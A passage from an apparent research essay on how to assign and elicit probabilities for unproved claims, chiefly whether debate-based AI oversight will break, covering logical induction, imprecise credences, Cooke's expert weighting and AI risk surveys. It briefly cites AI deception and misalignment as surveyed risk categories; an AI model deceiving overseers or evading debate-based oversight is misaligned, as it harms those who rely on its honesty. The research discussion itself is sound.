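2. Traders, which are computer programs, read the current and past prices and place orders. One share of a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
3. The reasoner must fill every order at her posted prices.
4. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far.

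A trader "exploits" the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor under any of these labellings but can rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never had more than about $5 at risk, and from then on it makes 50 cents every day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that at least one of two sentences must be true, but the axioms don't settle which. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the database shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

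The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A sequence of prices that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument that replaces the all-knowing bookmaker with programs that have limited computing power.

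Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists and describe one. Their algorithm runs through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and merges their orders into those of one giant trader, in which traders further down the list count for less. It then searches for prices at which the giant trader can make almost no money. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly to price changes. For example, the sentence "My price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is 49 cents, so everyone should buy it, but false if its price is 50 cents, so everyone should sell. The algorithm avoids this problem by admitting only traders whose orders change smoothly with the price, so that between the prices at which they buy and sell, there is one at which they do neither.

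The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges, because a trader could make unlimited profit from a price that kept swinging by buying low and selling high. The final prices obey all the rules of probability, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every contradiction. More usefully, the reasoner learns patterns long before it has proofs. If a simple program can list a series of theorems that are increasingly hard to prove, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could have learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. If efficient programs really can't predict far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, whereas the ordinary rules of probability require either $0 or $1.

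These guarantees concern only what happens eventually, not how good the probabilities are on any given day. A logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its probabilities on finitely many days. It could therefore assign 99% probability to every claim about debate, true or false, for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion.

We also cannot work out in advance how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 or 99.9 cents, and give a date after which the sentence's price must be above that threshold if the sentence is provable. We could then search both for a proof and for a day when the price was at or below one of the thresholds after its date. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays some distance below $1. We could then determine whether any given sentence is provable,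 which logicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It is best understood as a proof that uncertainty about logic can have strict rules of its own. A researcher can apply several of these rules to her credence in a theorem about debate, by keeping it consistent with the implications she knows about, using the frequency of truth among similar claims when she has nothing better, and avoiding 0 and 1 without a proof. But she can't use them to decide whether 70% is a better credence than 60%.

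The market also illustrates a problem with checking such credences when the claims are correlated. If a billion differently worded sentences all mean that one far-off digit of π is even, someone who can't compute the digit is right to give each a credence of 50%, yet the sentences will be either all true or all false. Similarly, twenty claims about debate could turn out mostly true or mostly false together if they all depend on whether important questions are stable.

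### Credences in famous conjectures

Mathematics is a good place to test these ideas because a proof can settle a conjecture beyond reasonable doubt, and mathematicians often discuss evidence for conjectures that are still unproved. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. The twin prime conjecture is the same claim with a gap of 2. Garrabrant and colleagues write that Zhang's result tempted them to raise their credence in the conjecture, and they ask how large the increase should be, but their theory does not provide a number.

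Checking examples can be misleading too. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is 906,150,257. Someone could have tested every case up to 900 million and reported 99.99% confidence in the conjecture, even though it is false.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was true with probability above 0.99999, and that complete certainty would cost $10 billion. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) modeled fair bets on unproved statements and considered how the model relates to such "semi-rigorous" mathematics. He concluded that semi-rigorous results would unavoidably be partly subjective.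 Two competent mathematicians might assign different probabilities given the same partial evidence, even though a machine could check a finished proof.

The computer scientist William Gasarch has repeatedly polled colleagues on whether P equals NP, which roughly means whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In his 2002 poll, 61 of 100 respondents thought P and NP were different and 9 thought they were the same, while most of the rest offered no opinion. By 2019, the share who thought them different had reached 88%. Like the CaML polls, though, these polls count how many people hold each view and don't measure how confident they are.

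The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, has been proved. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues had used the hypothesis as an example of a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence", without giving a number. By the ordinary rules of probability, their credence should already have been exactly 1, as should everyone's since 1859. But it would be odd to call every mathematician who had doubts irrational.

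We can use the proof to compare credences that people stated beforehand. Anyone who wrote 95% in 2016 came closer to the truth than someone who wrote 60%. But the proof doesn't show that 95% was the right response to the evidence of 2016, because a person can be close to the truth for bad reasons. Conjectures also tend to become famous when experts expect them to be true, so someone who gave 95% to every famous conjecture might do quite well without any mathematical judgment. A real test would need dated credences in many conjectures, including obscure and false ones.

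It would also have to separate the probability that a conjecture is true from the probability that somebody proves it soon. A mathematician in 2016 could sensibly have given 95% to the hypothesis and 2% to a proof within ten years. People who discuss debate can easily confuse the corresponding claims. "Good rules exist for unstable problems" and "theorists will find them before developers need them" need separate credences, and a funder probably cares more about the second.

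### One number or a range

Suppose the researcher accepts that she may have credences in unproved claims, but says she can't choose between 55% and 65%, or even between 30% and 80%. Is she failing to introspect, or is a range the correct answer?

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) treated exact probabilities largely as a mathematical convenience, and accepted that a person may be able to say only that a probability lies in a wide interval. To find the interval, he used what he called the device of imaginary results. For example, to find your credence that a man is telepathic, you can imagine him correctly guessing 20 random digits in a row. If that would make you think telepathy more likely than not, your starting credence must be above about 1 in 10²⁰. If three correct guesses wouldn't be enough, it must be below about 1 in 1,000.

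The same method works on a conjecture about debate. Suppose a computer search has a 90% chance of finding a counterexample if one exists. If a researcher would still think the conjecture probably false after one search found nothing, then by Bayes' theorem her starting credence in it must be below about 9%. If a second, independent search that also found nothing would lead her to think it probably true, her starting credence must be above about 1%. These two judgments give her a range without requiring her to guess a number directly.

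The philosopher James Joyce has made one of the best-known contemporary cases for imprecise credences, which represent a degree of belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. He thinks that credences should reflect the evidence, and that vague or incomplete evidence doesn't justify a single number. If you know that a coin is fair, a credence of exactly 50% in heads makes sense. But if the coin's bias could be anything, 50% seems to imply knowledge that you don't have, and Joyce would use the whole set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. A common way to picture this set is as a committee whose members each hold a precise credence, with you being confident of something only if they all are.

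Defenders of single numbers can plausibly reply that the difference between the coins shows up in how the credence would change. After ten heads in a row, someone who knows that the first coin is fair stays at 50%. If she began by treating every bias of the second coin as equally likely, her credence in heads on the next toss rises to 11 in 12, or about 92%. A single number can therefore come with a note on how easily new evidence would move it, which conveys much of what Joyce wanted the range to convey. Still, the assumption that every bias is equally likely needs a justification, and a natural equivalent for "debate breaks" is much harder to find.

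Adam Elga's 2010 argument against credence ranges is about action. Someone offers you two bets on a claim, one right after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both. The first loses you $10 if the claim is true and wins you $15 if it is false. The second wins you $15 if the claim is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

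Anyone with a precise credence will take at least one of the two bets, because the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%. But suppose your credence is the range from 10% to 80%. Some probabilities in that range make the first bet unfavorable, and others make the second unfavorable. Many rules for acting on ranges would therefore permit you to refuse each bet, and you would miss a guaranteed $5 from taking both.

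The natural response is to judge the two bets as a single plan. Every member of the committee agrees that taking both is better than refusing both, so you should never plan to refuse both. Elga then asks about someone who has already refused the first bet. The second bet pays the same whether or not the first was offered, so it is strange that this person should now have to take it. Those who judge by plans have to accept that the earlier refusal matters. You could instead bet according to the middle of your range, 45%, which leads you to take both bets. That avoids the loss, but the range then has no influence on what you do.

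For a funder, the argument is a practical reason to assess the portfolio as a whole. One grant might be valuable if debate works and another if it fails. A funder whose credence that debate works ranges from 30% to 80% could reject both if she judged each by its worst case, even though the pair would be a safe investment. The argument is a much weaker objection to *reporting* a range. A reader who sees "55%, but anything from 30% to 80% would be defensible" learns more than one who sees only "55%", and the funder can still use 55% when she has to choose.

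### Keeping ignorance apart from chance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends supplementing probability with two quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* measures the evidence for a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the evidence against it. The difference between the two measures ignorance about the claim.

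In Lohn's main example, you have seen only three faces of a die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- Belief is 1/6, or about 17%, because you know of one star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%, because every face except the two blank ones could have a star.
- Probability is 1/3, or about 33%, if you assume that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen.

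The last answer depends heavily on its assumption. If each hidden face has a chance q of carrying a star, the probability of rolling a star is (1 + 3q)/6. Setting q to 1/3, as in Lohn's answer, gives 33%, while treating each hidden face as a coin toss gives 42%. Neither assumption is a mistake, and both results lie between the Belief and the Plausibility. Reporting only "33%" omits that half the faces are hidden.

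Lohn suggests that experts report three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He applies the idea to an earlier study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The two groups could have the same Belief. If the sceptics' numbers were 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's were 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, they would agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Nobody knows whether this is so, because the study didn't collect these three numbers, but Lohn thinks the groups' written arguments suggest different levels of Belief.

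The conversion in this example is questionable. Lohn calculates probability as the certainty for a claim divided by the total certainty for and against it, which leaves out ignorance. The concerned group's 25% would then rest on 0.2% of the possible evidence. If we split their ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the same three numbers give almost exactly 50%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends far more on the method of conversion than on the evidence.

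Combining experts' judgments creates similar difficulties. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and on which rule the analyst uses. *Dempster's rule* discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while *Yager's rule* counts the contradiction as ignorance. Both rules are for experts with independent evidence, whereas *logarithmic pooling* is for experts who have judged the same evidence.

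| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe, from experts whom the analyst considers 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
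| The same | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Two experts' statements can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are no easier to elicit accurately than probability. People have also had much less practice with them. He defends them mainly as a way to think and communicate clearly about risk.

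That modest aim is the part of the proposal that helps most with debate. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The imaginary researcher gave 55% to the claim that the judge's verdicts would get worse during debate training. She might add that she assigns 0.2 to the evidence for the claim and 0.15 to the evidence against it, which leaves 0.65 for ignorance. Both methods of conversion then give a figure close to 55%. A colleague could arrive at the same 55% with 0.5 for and 0.4 against. They should respond differently to a new experiment, even though they gave the same probability.

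### Whether the numbers have any basis

Lohn still wants numerical estimates in some form, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give no weight to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say a forecaster has basically three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

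An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no comparable set of past cases, known as a reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence of whether anyone could control a superintelligent machine. Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they work out the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. No such theory exists for the future of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

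A good track record might justify trusting somebody's judgement even when she can't explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that we can learn almost nothing about very small probabilities from ordinary track records. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

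The argument about theory is weaker for "debate breaks", because theorems support parts of the claim. Reference classes are also somewhat easier to find. One could look at how earlier debate protocols fared, or at how often oversight methods that worked on small models kept working on larger ones. These classes are small and people will disagree about which to use, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that an event's uniqueness is a matter of degree. Their objection is also limited to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and a research funder choosing between grants is often a private decision-maker.

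Critics have answered that governments can't avoid judging the risk, because a decision to do nothing also depends on some view of how likely the danger is. This is true, but it shows only that decisions need weights, not that a figure from a survey deserves special authority. A better answer is that if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify treating the risk as negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. That is good advice for debate as well, and following it requires someone to specify the range.

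The demand for reasons is harder to answer. A policymaker who restricts what people may do has to explain why, and "an expert said 70%" is not an explanation. The same applies to a developer who asks the public to accept a system because debate will keep it honest. Both need to support the number with an argument whose evidence and assumptions other people can inspect.

The point about small probabilities also matters a lot for deployment, because track records are nearly useless for checking them. A few dozen settled questions can expose a forecaster whose credences of 30% or 70% are badly calibrated, but they can't test a developer's claim that debate has less than a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically. No forecaster could earn enough trust to support that figure by judgement alone, so the developer would have to build it up from proofs, tests and other safeguards.

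## How structured expert elicitation produces a number

For a less extreme credence, say between 20% and 80%, expert judgement may be the best evidence available. The usual way to collect it in AI safety is to poll many people and report the average or median. Risk analysts, by contrast, test the questions first, control what the experts hear from one another, and decide in advance how to combine the answers.

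### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, keeps the experts apart. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual sequence:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives a probability with written reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the numbers and the arguments, including those of the outliers.
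3. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle down.

Three rounds of a Delphi panel typically take three to four months. Answers are anonymous, so a famous professor can't sway the others by reputation. But experts who can't talk to each other can't easily find out that they have read a question differently. Someone who took "debate breaks" to mean an occasional wrong answer could drift towards the median of people who took it to mean that lying wins, and their agreement may mean little. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite reviews suggesting that Delphi panels can converge without becoming more accurate.

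The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. The experts investigate the question and privately give the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess.
2. They see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them. The facilitator asks, for example, what could make the true answer higher or lower.
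3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The analyst averages the second estimates. Nobody has to agree with anybody.

Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. If the question is about a quantity, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range, and the analyst rescales all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert thinks judges will get 70% of debates right, with a range from 60% to 76%, and is 50% confident in that range. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/50, which gives 54% to 79.6%. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, since adding experts beyond 6 to 12 helps little.

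In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the group itself produces the final answer. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes a process in which experts first make private judgements. An expert might name the values that divide a quantity's range into three or four equally likely parts, or distribute chips across bins. The experts then discuss their differences and agree on what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the discussion. They can therefore agree on a distribution that none of them holds personally.

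Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, calls this behavioural aggregation, in which a guided group shares information to reach a consensus. Hanea and colleagues object that such a consensus is hard to verify or reproduce, and that groups are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. The approach is still attractive for a theoretical claim, because if one expert out of ten finds a hole in a proof, the other nine should change their minds almost completely once they see it. A simple average of first impressions would give that expert's objection only a tenth of the weight. IDEA can produce the same change of mind if the discussion is good enough, and it still leaves a record of anyone who wasn't convinced.

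### Cooke's classical model

In their basic form, these protocols don't check whether the experts are good at giving probabilities. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the 1980s, does so with seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the real ones.

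For each quantity, an expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. If her probabilities are right, over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

Three invented experts, Anna, Ben and Clara, answer ten seed questions about unpublished oversight experiments. Each answer is a percentage, such as how often the judge was right.

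| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Typical 90% range | 20–80% | 40–60% | 48–52% |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 | 2.58 |
| Product of the two | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.005 |
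| Weight | 34% | 66% | 0% |

The *calibration score* is a p-value. It is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would do at least this badly by luck. The shares of true answers in Ben's four intervals were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the expected shares were 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Multiplying each of Ben's shares by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the expected share, then adding the results, gives 0.178. Multiplying this sum by twice the number of questions gives 3.56. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds 3.56 about 31% of the time, so Ben's score is about 0.31. Clara's score is tiny because six of her ten ranges missed the true answer, when only one should have.

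The *information score* measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over a range that the analyst sets, here 0 to 100%. In a typical answer, Ben puts 45% of his probability between 40% and 50%, a tenth of the range, and another 45% between 50% and 60%. The same kind of sum gives him an information score of 1.15. (For simplicity, each expert's average score over the ten questions equals the score for their typical answer.) Anna is better calibrated than Ben, but her ranges are so wide that we learn little from them.

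Because the scores multiply, an expert can't easily make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges. Clara's information score is about 11 times Anna's, but her calibration score is about 460 times lower. Experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst's software tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. If that cut-off is 0.05, Clara drops out, and Anna and Ben share the weight in proportion to the products of their scores.

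The analyst then asks the experts how likely it is that non-experts will choose the correct one of two answers less than 75% of the time after a debate between the strongest models of 2028. Anna says 60%, Ben says 80%, and Clara, who has great faith in judges, says 5%. The average is 48% with equal weights and 73% with Cooke's weights.

That is a big change to base on ten questions. If one of the two answers below Ben's range had fallen in the next interval up, his calibration score would have been 0.83 and his weight 84%.

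### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored performance weighting and equal weighting on the same seed questions used to set the weights, and performance weighting did better in all but one study. On average, its product of calibration and information was more than three times as high.

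This is an easy test to pass, because the weights depend on the same answers the panel is scored on. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the panel on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 5.5 million tries. However, the average advantage on new questions was only a factor of 1.63.

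It also came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, equally weighted panels had an average calibration score of 0.54 and performance-weighted panels 0.43, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss of calibration, worth accepting for much more informative answers, and that may well be true for an engineer choosing the height of a dyke. Someone worried mainly about overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights.

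Researchers have argued about these results for nearly two decades. Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights worked on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of his 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but later found none across 40.

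Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, so the panel gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then scores that forecast against the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the panel's forecast for heads to 32%. Colson and Cooke's own test instead holds out several questions at a time.

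In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Bolger and Rowe raised a more basic doubt about whether anyone could measure expertise reliably enough to base weights on it. Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts were real by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, and chance would produce only two or three such studies. Some experts really are better at these judgments than others, although the differences might be noise in about a fifth of panels.

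Nobody has shown how the weights perform on the questions the studies were meant to answer, because most of those answers are still unknown. All these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions. Individual experts' weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, eight of the 20 experts received weight under at least one choice of 13 questions, and seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it depending on which 13 were used.

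Cooke and colleagues compared ways to get a single best estimate from a panel of experts. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their full distributions with equal weights and then taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as averaging the distributions with performance weights. These ratios imply that performance weighting reduced errors by only about a ninth compared with equal weighting. Most of the improvement came from asking for distributions and averaging them before taking the median, which requires no seed questions.

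48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true number, 200. Averaging the ends of people's ranges is also risky. If one expert is sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another is sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Hemming and colleagues still recommend this kind of averaging for IDEA because it is quick and experts understand it, but they acknowledge that newer evidence counts against it.

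### What discussion does to accuracy

Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2011. Their 150 participants answered 155 questions between them, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Each person made a forecast, discussed the question online and then made a second forecast. After the discussion, most people's accuracy improved, and they also became more confident, giving narrower ranges.

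The study had no control group that thought again without talking, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion. People who posted more comments and shared more sources tended to be more accurate, but keen participants may have been better forecasters to begin with. More confident people were not reliably more accurate, so a researcher who gives a narrow range for "debate breaks" should not get extra weight for it unless she has shown that her probabilities are well calibrated.

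In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one person put it at 0.5 or below, but the other estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. The improvement was large because one person's estimate had been so far off. A median would have limited the outlier's effect without any discussion, but it would have done the same if everyone else had been wrong.

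*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), another test of the protocol, found that pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and that the modified Delphi procedure improved them further and helped clear up ambiguous language.

### Two large panels on AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Each expert chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24, and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

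On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no new measures. For "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design, the figure was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. For misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that people didn't intend, the figure fell by 8 points to 9%.

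The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth. Adding more experts of the same kind wouldn't reveal that error. Saeri and colleagues used no seed questions, and they caution that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

The questions wouldn't fully pass the clarity test either. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the global collapse of democracy, and experts may have pictured different ones. A loss of $50 billion belonged to no category, because "severe" ended at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" measures short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work, so the study contains no number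 for debate or any other alignment method.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of its expert panel, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the general public 35%. The institute also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

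The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The institute's experts put the chance that the smaller kind of event happens by 2031, if it happens at all, at about one in four. Combined with the 62%, that implies a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031 from any AI-related cause. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 to a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" alone, even though their threshold for deaths was far higher. The gap probably comes partly from the questions, since the Delphi study also counted intangible harms and didn't require the harm to come from a single event. Differences in who answered may also contribute.

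The institute's questions also have awkward cases. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

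### A panel of language models

Delphi studies are slow and expensive, and their results go out of date. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human experts with language models. They gave each of five copies of a model a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer. The copies gave estimates with reasons, another model summarised these anonymously, and the copies then revised their answers. An analyst can cheaply rerun such a panel whenever the evidence or the wording changes. Barrett and colleagues had earlier used simulated experts alongside human ones to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

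Checking whether the answers are any good is harder. Lorenz and Fritz wanted estimates of quantities that nobody can observe, such as the probability that a certain kind of attacker succeeds against a certain kind of target. One successful attack is consistent with a wide range of probabilities, so they looked for tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass. Its estimates of similar quantities that people can observe should be close to the truth, and they should improve with relevant information and get worse without it. Failing either test would disqualify the method. Agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons count only as supporting evidence, since experts can be wrong too.

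In the first test, the panel predicted how well AI agents had done on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and showed the panel the others. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other results. But the panellists answered only once, so the test did not measure whether the Delphi rounds helped.

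For the second test, the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks. On two of the three sets, the correlation with the true results fell below zero, and it rose above 0.9 when they restored the names. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, so the panel does use evidence, but mostly its knowledge of which agents are strong. That knowledge helps with predicting benchmark scores, but it is much less clear that it helps with judging whether a theorem about debate applies to future systems.

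Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In one, two human panels had differed by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel. Across the three studies, the models and the humans diverged most on long-range extrapolations, which are the hardest to check against the truth. The panellists' ranges were also too narrow. In the benchmark tests, the ranges contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

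The simulated discussion produced agreement with little sign of new information. In one study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round but only 0.5 after seeing the summary, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and Lorenz and Fritz advise treating disagreement between models as a better guide to uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

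### What a protocol can repair for theoretical claims

Cooke's model needs seed questions of the same kind as the real question, and alignment researchers have not agreed on any for claims about debate. To find some, Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the real question as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. This often brings to mind similar measurements that someone has made but not yet published. The approach should work well for claims about human judges, because research groups regularly have unpublished results from debate experiments.

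To test experts on mathematical claims, an analyst could show them several theorems with proofs, some sound and some with known mistakes, and ask how likely each is to hold. The early version of prover-estimator debate, with its faulty definition of stability, would be a good item for experts who don't know about the error. Each yes-or-no item gives less information than a set of percentiles, so the test would need many more than ten items.

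Seed questions cannot show who is good at judging debates between systems far beyond any that exist. An expert who did badly on questions about today's models could reply that those models are not in the regime that matters, and she might be right. Irving thinks the same of current debate experiments. Seed questions can therefore support weights for the narrower versions of "debate breaks", but for the broad version it would be more honest to weight experts equally and publish everyone's answers.

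Shared arguments are a harder problem to fix. Averaging improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel, but researchers who have all read the same few papers on obfuscated arguments are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the average of 272 experts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. According to Cooke and colleagues, very few experts in older elicitation studies had strongly correlated errors. But those studies mostly concerned measurable quantities, and experts on a theoretical claim have far less independent data.

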